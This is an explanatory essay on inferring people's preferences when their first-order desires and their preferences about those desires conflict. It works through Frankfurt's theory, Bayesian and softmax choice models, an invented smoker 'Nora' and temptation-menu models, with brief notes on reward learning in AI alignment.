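# Inferring a person's preferences when their first-order and higher-order preferences conflict

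## Preferences about preferences, and what a choice can show

People have preferences about their own preferences as well as about things. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want to be someone who does not want cigarettes. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long studied such conflicts, and AI researchers now do too, because these conflicts undermine the everyday inference from what a person chooses to what she wants.

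A woman accepts a cigarette at a party. The next day, she refuses a friend's offer of a free carton. The first choice suggests that she likes cigarettes, but the second suggests that she would rather not have them around. Perhaps she wants to smoke but wishes she didn't, and refused the carton for that reason. She might also smoke only at parties, or she might have no interest in tobacco and have taken the cigarette to please the host. Two choices are too few to tell these explanations apart, and we need some vocabulary to work out what would.

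### Wanting, and wanting to want

Most of that vocabulary comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt observes that many animals want things and make choices, and that some even seem to deliberate, but he thinks only humans also want to have, or not to have, certain desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or to be without, some first-order desire. The woman's desire for the cigarette is first-order, and a wish that this desire would go away would be second-order.

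Frankfurt also warns that we learn little from hearing that somebody "wants" something. A can want to do X even if the thought of X stirs no feeling in her, she believes she does not want to do it, and she would much rather do something else. He therefore uses the word *will* for a desire that moves a person all the way to action. Anyone who sees the woman light a cigarette learns something about her will at that moment, but very little about what else she wanted or whether she minded.

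Second-order desires divide in a similar way. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats narcotics addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what the craving was like. He wants to desire the drug but does not want to take it, and he may sensibly arrange things so that he could not get it if the craving came. This would be a *commitment choice*, one that removes or penalises the chooser's own later options. Refusing a carton could be another. Frankfurt adds that wanting to desire the drug does not mean the physician already desires it. The physician lacks a second-order *volition*, the wish that a particular desire be one's will. A smoker has a volition if she wants her desire to abstain to determine what she does at the next party.

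The distinction matters most in Frankfurt's comparison of three addicts, described in *Frankfurt's Theory*, a Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi course page. All three have the same addiction and take the drug. The unwilling addict wants both to take it and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to prevail. He struggles against the craving but gives in. The willing addict is content with his craving and would try to restore it if it began to fade. The third addict is a *wanton*, Frankfurt's word for a creature without second-order volitions. He may also feel torn between taking the drug and abstaining, but he has no preference about which desire wins. According to a Pomona College course page on the essay, wantons include all non-human animals, young children and some adults.

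These addicts can look identical to an observer who sees only their records of consumption, even though they differ in whether they struggle and in what they would do if the craving weakened or somebody offered a cure. An observer can also be misled when a person's behaviour matches what she would like to want. The willing addict, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains, acts freely but lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that he wants to act on the desire that moves him. The addiction would have moved him anyway. So a person can *endorse* a preference, meaning that she approves at a higher order of having it, even though her endorsement has no effect on her behaviour.

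### Why the conflict is not a contradiction

Economists and decision theorists mostly speak of preferences instead of desires, since a preference always ranks one thing above another. Frankfurt's distinctions apply to preferences too. A *first-order preference* is about things or actions, and a *second-order preference* is about one's own first-order preferences. A *higher-order preference*, or meta-preference, is any preference about preferences or about how one decides. There can be orders above the second. For example, a woman who wishes she were less bothered by her own taste for cigarettes has a third-order preference.

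Stated this way, the reluctant smoker can sound incoherent. She prefers smoking, yet she somehow also prefers not smoking. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey found a way of writing her state down that removes the appearance of incoherence, in "Preference among Preferences", an article in *The Journal of Philosophy* (1974). His device, which Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, examines in detail, is a connective, "pref", that joins two sentences into a longer one. Because the result is again a sentence, it can itself stand on either side of another "pref". Let S be "she smokes" and ¬S be "she does not smoke". Her first-order preference is then

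S pref ¬S

and her second-order preference is

(¬S pref S) pref (S pref ¬S).

In words, she would rather be someone who preferred abstaining than someone who preferred smoking.

The reluctant smoker's preferences do not contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* lists asymmetry among the properties usually taken to be part of the meaning of strict preference. Asymmetry means that if A pref B, then it is false that B pref A. The woman would violate it if S pref ¬S and ¬S pref S were both true of her, but only S pref ¬S is. Her second-order preference, (¬S pref S) pref (S pref ¬S), includes ¬S pref S only as something she would like to be true, and as the physician example showed, wanting something to be true does not make it true. To contradict herself at the second order, she would also have to hold the reverse ranking, (S pref ¬S) pref (¬S pref S), which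 she does not.

This shows that her preferences are consistent, but only in the sense that they satisfy asymmetry, which is a weak requirement. Some philosophers argue from stronger assumptions that even a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has. If they are right, Jeffrey's formulas describe a smoker who is possible but not rational. That is still enough for someone trying to find out what an actual smoker wants.

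A conflict between two first-order preferences is easy to mistake for a conflict between a first-order and a second-order preference. Suppose the woman enjoys smoking and also cares about her lungs. Then she ranks S above ¬S for pleasure and ¬S above S for health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these *partial* preferences, because each considers a single aspect of the options, and contrasts them with a *total* preference, the ranking all things considered. Both of her partial preferences are about smoking, not about a preference, so neither is second-order, and a wanton could have the same conflict. She acquires a second-order preference only when she considers her own liking for cigarettes and would rather not have it.

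The economist Amartya Sen made a related proposal in "Rational Fools" (1977), suggesting that we rank the rankings themselves. A person might arrange several possible orderings of the same options from the one she would most like to have to the one she would least like to have. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) ranks individual comparisons instead of whole orderings, drawing on AGM, a standard theory of belief change named after its authors' initials. Suppose someone ranks item 1 above 2 and 2 above 3, and then has to accept that 3 is better than 1. Adding the new comparison creates a circle, so she must give up "1 above 2" or "2 above 3", or both. Which one she keeps depends on which comparison she values more. Haret and Wallner point out that an observer who sees what she keeps can work out how she ranks the comparisons. The way a person changes her preferences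 can therefore be evidence about her preferences among preferences, assuming that such a ranking guides the change.

### Preferences that depend on circumstances, or on other people

Two other kinds of preference can produce puzzling choices without any second-order preference. A *conditional preference* holds only under certain facts, circumstances or sets of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the fruit basket or go without dessert. She goes without to be polite, but she would have taken the apple if the basket had also held an orange.

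Erna's choices violate property α, a condition on rational choice which requires that an option chosen from a set also be chosen from any subset that contains it. But she isn't confused. She likes apples and dislikes taking the last piece of fruit, so "an apple" describes her options too coarsely. The encyclopedia makes the same point about coffee and tea: nobody prefers coffee to tea as such, since one person may be thinking of drinking it and another of stocking it in a shop. Similarly, a cigarette outdoors with friends and a carton in the kitchen might be such different things to the woman at the party that her two choices reveal no conflict among her preferences, whether first-order or higher-order.

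A *preference about others' preferences* is about what another person wants, feels or intends. If the woman took the cigarette because she did not want the host to feel rebuffed, her preference was about the host's feelings rather than the tobacco. Like a second-order preference, this kind is about a state of mind, but the mind is someone else's. A person can care a great deal about what her host feels without having any opinion on her own cravings.

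### From choices to preferences

Economics has a strong tradition of tying preference to choice. A *revealed preference* is the ranking that a person's choices would express if she always chose what she prefers. A *stated preference* is what she says she prefers. Stated preferences have one large advantage, since people can use them to express second-order preferences directly, as in "I wish I didn't want these." But people lie, and if Frankfurt is right, they can also be sincerely mistaken about what they want. The weakness of revealed preference is that it assumes people always choose what they prefer, which their choices alone cannot establish.

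At the party, the smoker chose a cigarette over nothing, and the next day she chose nothing over a carton. Conditions such as property α don't apply to this pair of choices, because the cigarette was not on offer the next day and the carton was not on offer at the party. The choices look strange only if we also assume what economists call *monotonicity*, that more of a good is always better than less. Under that assumption, nobody who counts cigarettes as a good would turn down a free carton. Without it, the choices are no longer strange, but they reveal only that she preferred a cigarette to none that evening and no carton to a carton the next day, which the observer roughly knew already.

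To get further the observer needs a *choice model*, an assumption about how preferences and beliefs produce choices, including the errors people typically make. Schematically,

choice = model(preferences, beliefs, options).

The observer sees the choice and perhaps the options, so any conclusion about preferences rests on a guess about everything else. What the person believed can completely change that conclusion. If the woman thought the carton was stolen, her refusal may have been about theft rather than smoking. If she thought the cigarette was herbal, her acceptance is poor evidence of a taste for nicotine.

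The model of how she chooses matters just as much, even when her beliefs are perfectly accurate, because the same two choices are evidence of different things under different models. If she always takes whatever she most prefers at that moment, accepting the cigarette shows that she preferred it to nothing at that moment. If she takes anything people hand her after two drinks, accepting it shows almost nothing. If she tends to give in to cravings that she would rather resist, accepting it is evidence of a craving, and her refusal, made with no lit cigarette in front of her, is better evidence of what she would like to want. Other kinds of evidence can make one model more plausible than another, and once the rival explanations are laid out, we can put rough numbers on them. But treating her acceptance at the party as a lapse, and not as what she really preferred, also requires a *normative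 assumption* about what counts as a preference and what counts as an error, which we cannot get from behaviour.

This problem arises in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Some systems learn a *reward function* from a person's behaviour, a numerical score for outcomes that represents what the person wants, and then act to raise the score. Haret and Wallner remark that an artificial agent dealing with humans will have to learn their preferences and cannot do so instantaneously, so it must presumably revise its estimate over time. Suppose such a system does the woman's shopping and has only the party and the carton as evidence. If it assumes that people choose what they prefer, and gives most weight to the party, it will order cigarettes and satisfy the craving. If its choice model treats the party as a lapse, it will keep cigarettes out of the house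 and act on her wish to be rid of the craving, though whether that wish should take priority is a separate question. If she took the cigarette only to be kind to the host, both versions of the system respond to a craving she does not have.

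## Setting out the rival explanations and weighing them

Call the woman at the party Nora. She accepted the cigarette and refused the free carton, and now she also tells her sister that she wishes she did not want to smoke. At least five explanations fit these three facts:

- She is a contented smoker, and she lied to her sister.
- She is an unwilling smoker, who wants cigarettes and has a second-order preference not to want them.
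- She smokes only in company, which is a conditional preference.
- She cares what her companions want, and smoking as such does not interest her.
- She has no settled preference about smoking and could have gone either way each time.

None of the facts rules out any of the five explanations. Even a contented smoker might turn down a carton because it is the wrong brand. But the facts are more likely under some explanations than others, and we can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each one accordingly.

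### Bayes' rule over explanations

For an explanation E and a set of observations D, the rule is

P(E | D) = P(D | E) × P(E) / P(D).

P(E) is the *prior*, the probability of the explanation before the observer has seen any evidence. P(D | E) is the *likelihood*, the probability that the person would behave this way if the explanation were true. P(D) is the average of the likelihoods over all the listed explanations, weighted by their priors. Dividing by it makes the results add up to 1. P(E | D) is the *posterior*, the probability of the explanation after the observer has seen the evidence.

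An observation supports an explanation only if it would have been less likely under the alternatives. Contented smokers nearly always accept a cigarette at a party, but so do people who smoke only at parties, so we can learn little from Nora's acceptance about which kind of smoker she is.

### The softmax rule

To fill in the likelihoods, an observer needs a choice model. The most common one is the *softmax* rule, which makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(β × utility):

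P(option i) = exp(β × Uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β × Uⱼ)

Here Uᵢ is the utility of option i, a number for how much the person wants it, and the sum is over all the options she had. Economists call this the logit model, and AI researchers often call it Boltzmann rationality. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it is one of three models behind most current inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, which infer a reward function from behaviour. The other two are perfectly optimal choice and another model that uses a softmax.

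The number β measures how reliably the person takes what she wants more. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best option. In between, she usually takes the better option, and small mistakes are more common than large ones. Suppose accepting a cigarette is worth one unit more to someone than declining it. She accepts 50% of the time if β is 0, 73% if β is 1 and 95% if β is 3.

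β has no meaning apart from the units of utility, because the formula contains only the product of the two. If we double every utility and halve β, all the probabilities stay the same. For this reason Bierlaire, in *Logit with multiple alternatives*, a set of lecture slides, simply fixes the scale at 1. Someone who accepts 73% of the time may have a weak preference that she follows carefully or a strong one that she follows carelessly, and these choices can't tell us which. Other evidence may help. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, point out that choices show the direction of a preference but little of its strength, whereas fast decisions suggest a strong preference and slow ones suggest hesitation. It would be useful to know how long Nora looked at the cigarette before she took it.

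The randomness can also be interpreted in more than one way. In Bierlaire's derivation, the person always takes the option with the highest total utility, but the observer can't see part of that total and treats it as random. A low β then reflects the observer's ignorance rather than the chooser's carelessness. If Nora's choices look erratic, she may be choosing haphazardly, or the observer may have left out something she cares about, such as what she would like to want.

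A more serious weakness is that softmax errors have no direction, whereas human errors often do. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Random slips would not all go the same way, so an observer who allows only for them will conclude that this person values smoking. The paper's own model adds false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. It was tested on a simulated diner who walked to a doughnut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once, taking a long detour to the café that avoided passing a doughnut shop. The model gave a 59% probability that the diner preferred the café. A model without discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. Among 50 human judges, 54% chose the café (with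 a margin of error of 7 points), so the judges were close to evenly split, but about half of them did not simply count visits.

### How observers rank choices as evidence

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) tested whether ordinary observers weigh choices in roughly this Bayesian way. Its model uses softmax without β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1, and adds up the utilities of the items in each option.

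In a simplified case from the paper, each kind of candy is worth either 1 or 2 to the chooser, with a 40% chance of being worth 2. If she takes a bag that holds only candy X over a bag with A and a bag with B, the probability that X is worth 2 to her rises from 40% to 56%. If she rejects only one bag, it rises to 51%. If she takes a bag with both X and A over a bag with B, it rises to only 45%, since she might have wanted A, or just more candy. If both bags contain X, her choice leaves the probability at 40%.

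In their first experiment, 85 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University each received 47 cards. Each card showed someone's choice among one to five options, and the chosen option always included item X. The items were candies for 43 students and electric shocks to different parts of the body for the other 42. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a preference for X or, for shocks, a tolerance for it.

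Jern and colleagues dropped five outliers and compared the average rankings with the model's. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.98 for candies and 0.90 for shocks. They had not fitted the model to the students' answers. Students in the candy group gave the top rank to someone who chose X alone over a bag of four other candies, and they put the cards with only one option at the bottom.

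Both parts of Bayes' rule mattered. When Jern and colleagues ranked the candy cards only by how likely each choice would be if the person liked X best, the correlation with the students' rankings fell to −0.51. Likelihood alone is misleading because everyone takes X when it is the only thing on offer, whether or not they like it best. Ranking the cards only by how surprising each choice was did better, at 0.74, but still fell well short of the full model. The exact choice rule mattered less. A *probit* rule, which assumes a different distribution for the hidden part of utility, gave correlations of 0.97 for candies and 0.90 for shocks. A rule that made probability proportional to utility gave 0.96 for candies but only 0.71 for shocks.

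The evidence from the shocks is also weaker when the Bayesian model is compared with an older account in social psychology, which says that observers use a checklist of features, such as how many options the person passed up. Jern and colleagues built a regression from ten such features. For candies, it could not match the Bayesian model even with all ten. For shocks, two features were enough to beat the model on the average rankings, although the regression did worse on cards it had not been fitted to. A single feature described the rankings of 21 of the 39 remaining students in the shock group better than the Bayesian model did. Many people may therefore use a simple rule of thumb to reason about unpleasant options.

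A second experiment asked 160 online participants which of two choosers liked candy X more. It repeated and extended a 1974 study by the psychologist Darren Newtson, who had proposed that a choice is better evidence of liking X when the chosen option contains fewer other things, and when the person gave up more to get it. In one pair, these two rules conflict and don't settle the answer. Lee takes X and A, leaving two bags of two candies each, while Rachel takes X alone, leaving two bags of one candy each. The Bayesian model slightly favours Rachel, and so did the participants. Their average answers went in the direction the model predicted for all eight pairs, though the experiment was too small to test whether the strength of their judgments also matched.

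In the third experiment, 30 online participants judged eight more pairs, chosen to test whether observers expect people always to take the best option. If they did, they would learn nothing from seeing someone make the same choice again. But participants treated repeated choices as further evidence, as if they assumed a finite β, and in all eight pairs their average judgment agreed with the softmax model rather than with perfect maximisation.

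The choosers in these experiments were all hypothetical and had no real preferences to check against, so the results show how observers reason but not how often they are right. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave the 47 choices to several language models. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its inferences correlated with people's at 0.97. Yet when it had to predict what people would choose in 9,831 problems about gambles, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble of highest expected value, while people's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. Liu and colleagues argue that human observers also overestimate how rational others are. If so, we allow for too little noise in people's choices, and may infer too much about someone's preferences from a single act, such as smoking one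 cigarette.

### Nora's numbers

The table applies Bayes' rule to Nora, an invented case with invented priors and likelihoods. Each likelihood is the probability of the observation if the explanation in that row is true.

| Explanation | Prior | Accepts cigarette | Refuses carton | Tells sister she wishes she didn't want to smoke | Prior × likelihoods | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented smoker who lies | .35 | .9 | .1 | .4 | .0126 | 6% |
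| Unwilling smoker | .20 | .6 | .8 | .9 | .0864 | 45% |
| Smokes only in company | .20 | .9 | .7 | .3 | .0378 | 19% |
| Cares what companions want, not about smoking | .10 | .8 | .8 | .6 | .0384 | 20% |
| No settled preference | .15 | .5 | .5 | .5 | .0188 | 10% |

For the unwilling smoker, the product is .20 × .6 × .8 × .9 = .0864. The five products add up to .194, so the posterior for the unwilling smoker is .0864 / .194, or 45%.

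The contented smoker would accept either the cigarette or the carton with probability .9. In softmax terms, both choices correspond to a β-times-utility advantage of about 2.2 for accepting, so one steady taste for cigarettes explains both. The unwilling smoker has an advantage of about 0.4 for accepting the cigarette and about 1.4 for *refusing* the carton. A single utility for cigarettes can't produce both. The carton must be worse for some further reason. In her case, she would rather not feed a craving she wishes she didn't have. The person who smokes only in company also has a further reason, but hers is that a carton is mostly for smoking alone.

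The contented liar starts as the most probable explanation, and its probability is 41% after the cigarette. Nora's refusal of the carton lowers it to 9%, because a contented smoker would turn down free cigarettes only one time in ten. That estimate may be too low. If Nora is fussy about brands and the probability of refusal should be .5, the contented liar ends at 26% and the unwilling smoker at 35%.

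The explanation that Nora is an unwilling smoker leads only because of what she told her sister. Based on her two choices alone, it has a probability of 27%, compared with 35% for the explanation that she smokes only in company. But she is three times as likely to have said what she did if she is an unwilling smoker than if she smokes only in company (.9 against .3), which reverses the order. The case for a second-order preference therefore rests heavily on her statement, and how likely she was to make it depends on who was listening and what she stood to gain.

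The evidence barely separates the unwilling smoker from the companion-pleaser, who takes the cigarette to please her host, has no use for a carton, and may be telling her sister what her sister wants to hear. Multiplying the three likelihoods gives .432 for the unwilling smoker and .384 for the companion-pleaser. The unwilling smoker leads by 45% to 20% mostly because her prior was twice as high. If all five explanations had started with equal priors, the lead would have been 37% to 33%. An observer who disagrees about the priors could therefore reasonably disagree about Nora. To decide between the two explanations, the observer would need to learn something on which their predictions differ sharply, such as whether Nora would secretly take a pill that removed the craving.

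Even with these priors, the probability that Nora is an unwilling smoker is 45%, so concluding that she is one is more likely to be wrong than right, although no other single guess is better.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the observations are independent *given the explanation*. Once we know what kind of smoker Nora is, learning that she refused the carton should not change how likely she is to complain to her sister. This assumption is standard. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which it credits to Ramachandran and Amir (2007). In that method, the likelihood of a whole record is the product of one softmax term per action. Jern and colleagues make the same assumption when they apply their model to several choices by one person.

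This assumption could easily fail for Nora. Suppose she watched a documentary about lung cancer, refused the carton an hour later and rang her sister that evening. One fright could have caused both the refusal and the remark, even in someone who normally smokes at parties without worrying about it. The remark would then be weaker evidence than the table implies. If it added nothing, the probabilities would stay as they were after the two choices, with smoking only in company the most probable explanation.

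Repetition makes the error grow. If Nora says the same thing to her sister again and the observer multiplies by the last column of likelihoods a second time, the probability of the unwilling smoker rises from 45% to 61%. Ten such remarks would favour the unwilling smoker over the company smoker by a factor of about 59,000. The repeated complaint is much weaker evidence than that, because whatever made Nora say it once, honest or not, probably made her repeat it. An observer can avoid overcounting by treating the ten remarks as one observation, or by estimating how likely each remark is given the ones before it.

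### When the true explanation is not on the list

Bayes' rule divides the probability among the listed explanations, so their posteriors add up to 100% even if all of them are false. Suppose Nora is an unwilling smoker, but the observer has never thought of second-order preferences and lists only the other four explanations. The same evidence then gives 12% to the contented liar, 35% to smoking only in company, 36% to caring about companions and 17% to no settled preference. The observer is certain that Nora has no unwelcome craving, because none of the four explanations includes one.

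More data doesn't always help. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last possible day. They simulated an observer who assumes that Alice chooses optimally apart from softmax noise. After she puts the work off for six days, this observer is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. When she finally does it, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it began, because the observer now attributes the whole sequence to noise. A second observer, who also allows for hyperbolic discounting, never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care.

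The list can also leave out explanations that depend on what the person believes. For example, none of the five explanations for Nora covers the case where she refused the carton because she thought it was stolen.

The observer can also be mistaken about what her options were. If Nora could not have declined the cigarette without causing a scene, accepting it is weak evidence of anything. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), which studies robots that learn from human feedback, found that some errors about a person's options do no harm on average, while others change what the robot infers and how well it performs. Softmax adds another difficulty because it counts near-identical options separately. Jern and colleagues illustrate this with a commuter who drives to work. Their model infers a stronger preference for driving if she could have taken a red bus or an identical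 blue bus than if there was only one bus. By the same logic, Nora would seem more averse to cigarettes if her friend had held out two cartons and let her pick one.

One way to notice a missing explanation is to estimate β instead of treating it as known. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had a robot arm estimate β along with the person's goal. In one of their scenarios, a person pushes the arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but none of the goals the robot can represent involves distance from the table. Her push looks far from optimal under every one of those goals, so the estimate of β is low for all of them. The robot can take this as a sign that none of these goals explains the push, instead of settling on whichever wrong goal fits best.

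Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when a wrong explanation happens to fit well, since the robot then mistakes the gap in its list for slight noise. This happens with Nora's three observations. If the list omits the unwilling smoker, the best remaining explanation still gives the observations a likelihood of .384, against .432 for the true one, so the fit gives no sign that an explanation is missing. Bobu and colleagues think the only cure is much more input, varied enough that no single wrong explanation can account for all of it.

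In the meantime, the "no settled preference" row can serve as a rough check for a missing explanation. It gives every observation a probability of .5, as softmax does for any choice between two options when β is 0. An explanation that predicts Nora's behaviour worse than a coin toss will therefore lose probability relative to this row, as the contented liar already has. If the row's share of the probability kept rising with more observations, the observer would have good reason to look for a sixth explanation.

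## Testing for a preference about one's own preferences

Nora has taken a cigarette, turned down a carton and complained to her sister. From these facts, an observer can assign only a 45% probability to her being an unwilling smoker. Nobody has yet offered her a way to get rid of her craving, and the observer needs to see choices like that, which bear more directly on the craving, to be more certain.

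Nora could make a commitment, such as asking her friends never to give her a cigarette, even if she begs. She could pay for a smaller menu of options, for instance by booking a more expensive hotel because it bans smoking. Or she could change her desires, perhaps by taking a drug that dulls the craving. Taking the drug is much better evidence of a second-order preference because it changes what she wants to do, while the request and the hotel change what she is able to do. Economists have mostly studied commitment and smaller menus, and their models help explain why these choices are such ambiguous evidence.

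### Paying for a smaller menu

In this literature, a *menu* is a set of options from which a person will choose later. Someone who always takes what she most prefers has no reason to want a smaller menu, since an extra option either improves on the others or makes no difference. If she wants a smaller menu, the extra option must bother her in some way.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, give the example of a woman who wants a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning, but knows that by lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. She can go to a vegetarian restaurant, or she can go somewhere that serves both and resist. Their model gives every option two numbers. The *commitment ranking* u measures how much she values the option when it is the only one on the menu. The *temptation ranking* v measures how strong her urge for it will be when she chooses.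 The value of a menu A is then

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over all the options in A. The first maximum picks out the option she will choose, and the second picks out the most tempting one. If they are the same option, v cancels and the menu is worth the u of that option. If they differ, she loses the difference in v between them, which Gul and Pesendorfer interpret as the cost of self-control.

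Suppose a smoker decides in the afternoon what will be available to her in the evening. For abstaining, u is 5 and v is 0. For smoking, u is 1 and v is 3.

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Smoke | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Abstain or smoke | 5 | 3 | 2 |

When she has both options she abstains, because abstaining totals 5 and smoking totals 4, but resisting the cigarettes lowers the menu's value by 3, to 2. In the afternoon she would therefore give up anything worth less than 3 units to have the cigarettes taken away. If v for smoking were 6 instead of 3, she would smoke, and the larger menu would be worth 7 − 6 = 1, the same as if smoking were her only option. She would then give up as much as 4 units to avoid that menu.

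An observer who saw only her evenings would miss the conflict in both cases, taking her for a non-smoker in the first and a contented smoker in the second. In *Temptation* (2011), a survey of such models, Lipman and Pesendorfer make the same point about food, noting that menu choices can distinguish someone struggling to eat fewer calories from someone who simply enjoys rich meals. Ordinary observers seem to have some sense of the problem. According to *How Self-Control Shapes the Meaning of Choice* (2017), an article in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, people usually treat a free choice as a sign of what someone prefers, but less so when self-control is involved.

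Gul and Pesendorfer derive their formula from four conditions on how a person ranks menus. Three adapt standard assumptions: she can rank all menus consistently, small changes to a menu do not make her ranking jump, and mixing two menus with the same third menu does not reverse their order. The fourth, *Set Betweenness*, concerns temptation. If she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, a menu that combines them must be no better than A and no worse than B. The smoker's values of 5, 2 and 1 satisfy this. A dessert buffet might violate it, because if each extra cake adds to the strain, the whole buffet could be worse than either half. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that their model rules out such cumulative temptation.

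Within the model, preferring the smaller menu shows that the missing option is a temptation. It doesn't show a second-order preference, because u and v both rank options like smoking and abstaining, not the smoker's own preferences. To prefer the smaller menu, she only needs to care in the afternoon about not smoking and foresee that not smoking will be hard.

A person could even choose the smaller menu while having the *opposite* second-order preference. If Frankfurt's physician, who wants to crave the drug but not take it, locks his medicine cabinet, his choice looks the same as that of an addict who hates the craving and locks his.

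### What a second-order preference would predict

Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, tries to model the second-order preference itself. To prefer "preferring coffee to beer" over "preferring beer to coffee", on this account, is to put a higher value on willingly giving up beer for coffee than on willingly giving up coffee for beer. What the person ranks are *acts of choosing*, each of which consists of an option x and the menu A from which she took it. The value of an act of choosing is

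V(x, A) = w(x) − w(r(A)).

The function w is her ideal ranking, the one she thinks she ought to have. (Ji calls it v, but this report uses w to avoid confusion with temptation.) The reference option r(A) is the option on the menu that she judges her choice against. If she does better than the reference, V is positive, which Ji interprets as pride. If she does worse, V is negative, and she may feel guilt or disappointment. A menu with one option always gives V = 0, because she has not willingly given anything up.

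The same act can reveal different preferences depending on what else the person could have chosen. In one of Ji's examples, an investor wants a business partner who cares about money. One candidate took $10 when the alternative was nothing, and another took $20 when he could have had $30. The first candidate is the better partner despite ending up with less, because the second passed up a larger amount.

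If the menu never changes, w(r(A)) is constant, and the formula reduces to an ordinary ranking of options. Watching Nora choose between smoking and abstaining at a hundred parties would therefore not reveal a second-order preference of this kind. Ji thinks this is one reason people have been sceptical of second-order preferences, since earlier work often considered a smoker with the same two options every time.

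People also care about outcomes, so Ji adds a term for them, which gives

u(x) + w(x) − w(r(A)).

Suppose a woman likes beer more than coffee (u is 5 for beer and 1 for coffee) but thinks she ought to prefer coffee (w is 6 for coffee and 0 for beer). These numbers are invented, but Ji describes two extreme attitudes she could have.

In the first, which Ji calls pure paternalism, the reference is always the most ideal option available, so she can feel guilt but never pride. She gets 5 in a bar that serves only beer. If the bar also serves coffee, beer gives her 5 + 0 − 6 = −1 and coffee gives her 1 + 6 − 6 = 1, so she orders coffee but is worse off than if only beer were available. She would therefore pay to drink in a bar without coffee. Ji (2024), an earlier version of the same paper, connects this with experiments in which people avoided opportunities to help others.

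In the second case, pure libertarianism, the reference is the least ideal option, so she can feel pride but never guilt. Ordering coffee when beer is also available now gives her 1 + 6 − 0 = 7, more than the 5 she gets in the beer-only bar or the 1 she gets in a café with only coffee. She would therefore pay to keep beer available so that she could turn it down.

She has the same second-order preference in both cases, but she fails the commitment test in both because she would not pay to have the beer removed. Adding beer to a coffee-only menu makes no difference to her if she has the guilty attitude, and makes the menu better for her if she has the proud one. So a person can fail the commitment test despite having a strong second-order preference, just as she can pass it without having one.

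In the guilty case, the value of a menu is max[u(x) + w(x)] − max w(y). This is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, except that w represents an ideal instead of a temptation. Ji shows that most existing models of menu choice are special cases of the same formula. When someone pays to remove an option, we cannot tell from the formula whether she was afraid of choosing it or ashamed of not choosing it. We can guess for coffee and beer, but we might not be able to for a less familiar pair of options.

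Ji's own suggestion is to look for people who remove the *best* outcome from their menu. For example, a man dividing money between himself and a stranger expects to be selfish, but would be proud of choosing a fair split over a selfish one. Suppose a third split is added that gives each of them more than either of the others would. Choosing it would show nothing about his character because it is the obvious choice, so he might prefer not to have it on the menu. Temptation alone would give him no reason to remove it. Ji expects people to remove such an option only when the differences in money are small enough for pride to outweigh them.

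Even a person who did this would show only how she wants to *choose*, because by "preferring a preference" Ji means preferring to behave as if one had it. This is closer to Frankfurt's second-order volition than to his broader notion of a second-order desire. Ji mentions a killer who has decided not to kill but still wishes he were free of the desire to. The model doesn't cover that kind of wish, which is the kind Nora expressed to her sister.

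Ji presents the paper as the first to build second-order preferences, as distinct from second-order desires, into microeconomics. *Self-Control through Second-Order Preferences* (Nehring, 2006) had already linked these preferences to self-control.

### Temptation and false belief as the rival account

Suppose Nora walks home the long way around a park to avoid a shop that sells cigarettes. Evans and colleagues' model of a diner choosing between doughnuts and a vegetarian café, discussed earlier, can explain such a detour without assuming that she dislikes her craving or has any other preference about her preferences.

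Their model multiplies the value of an outcome that is d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures how strongly the person discounts the future. If k = 1 and each step is one day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so she takes $100 now instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days only about $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind on the thirtieth day and takes the $100.

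Her response to this depends on whether she expects it. A *naive* person assumes her future self will value things as she does now. A *sophisticated* person correctly predicts her future choices and plans around them.

For example, suppose a meal at the café is worth 10 and a doughnut is worth 6. One doughnut shop is 7 steps away. The café is 10 steps away by a route that passes a second doughnut shop at step 9, or 12 steps by a route that passes neither shop.

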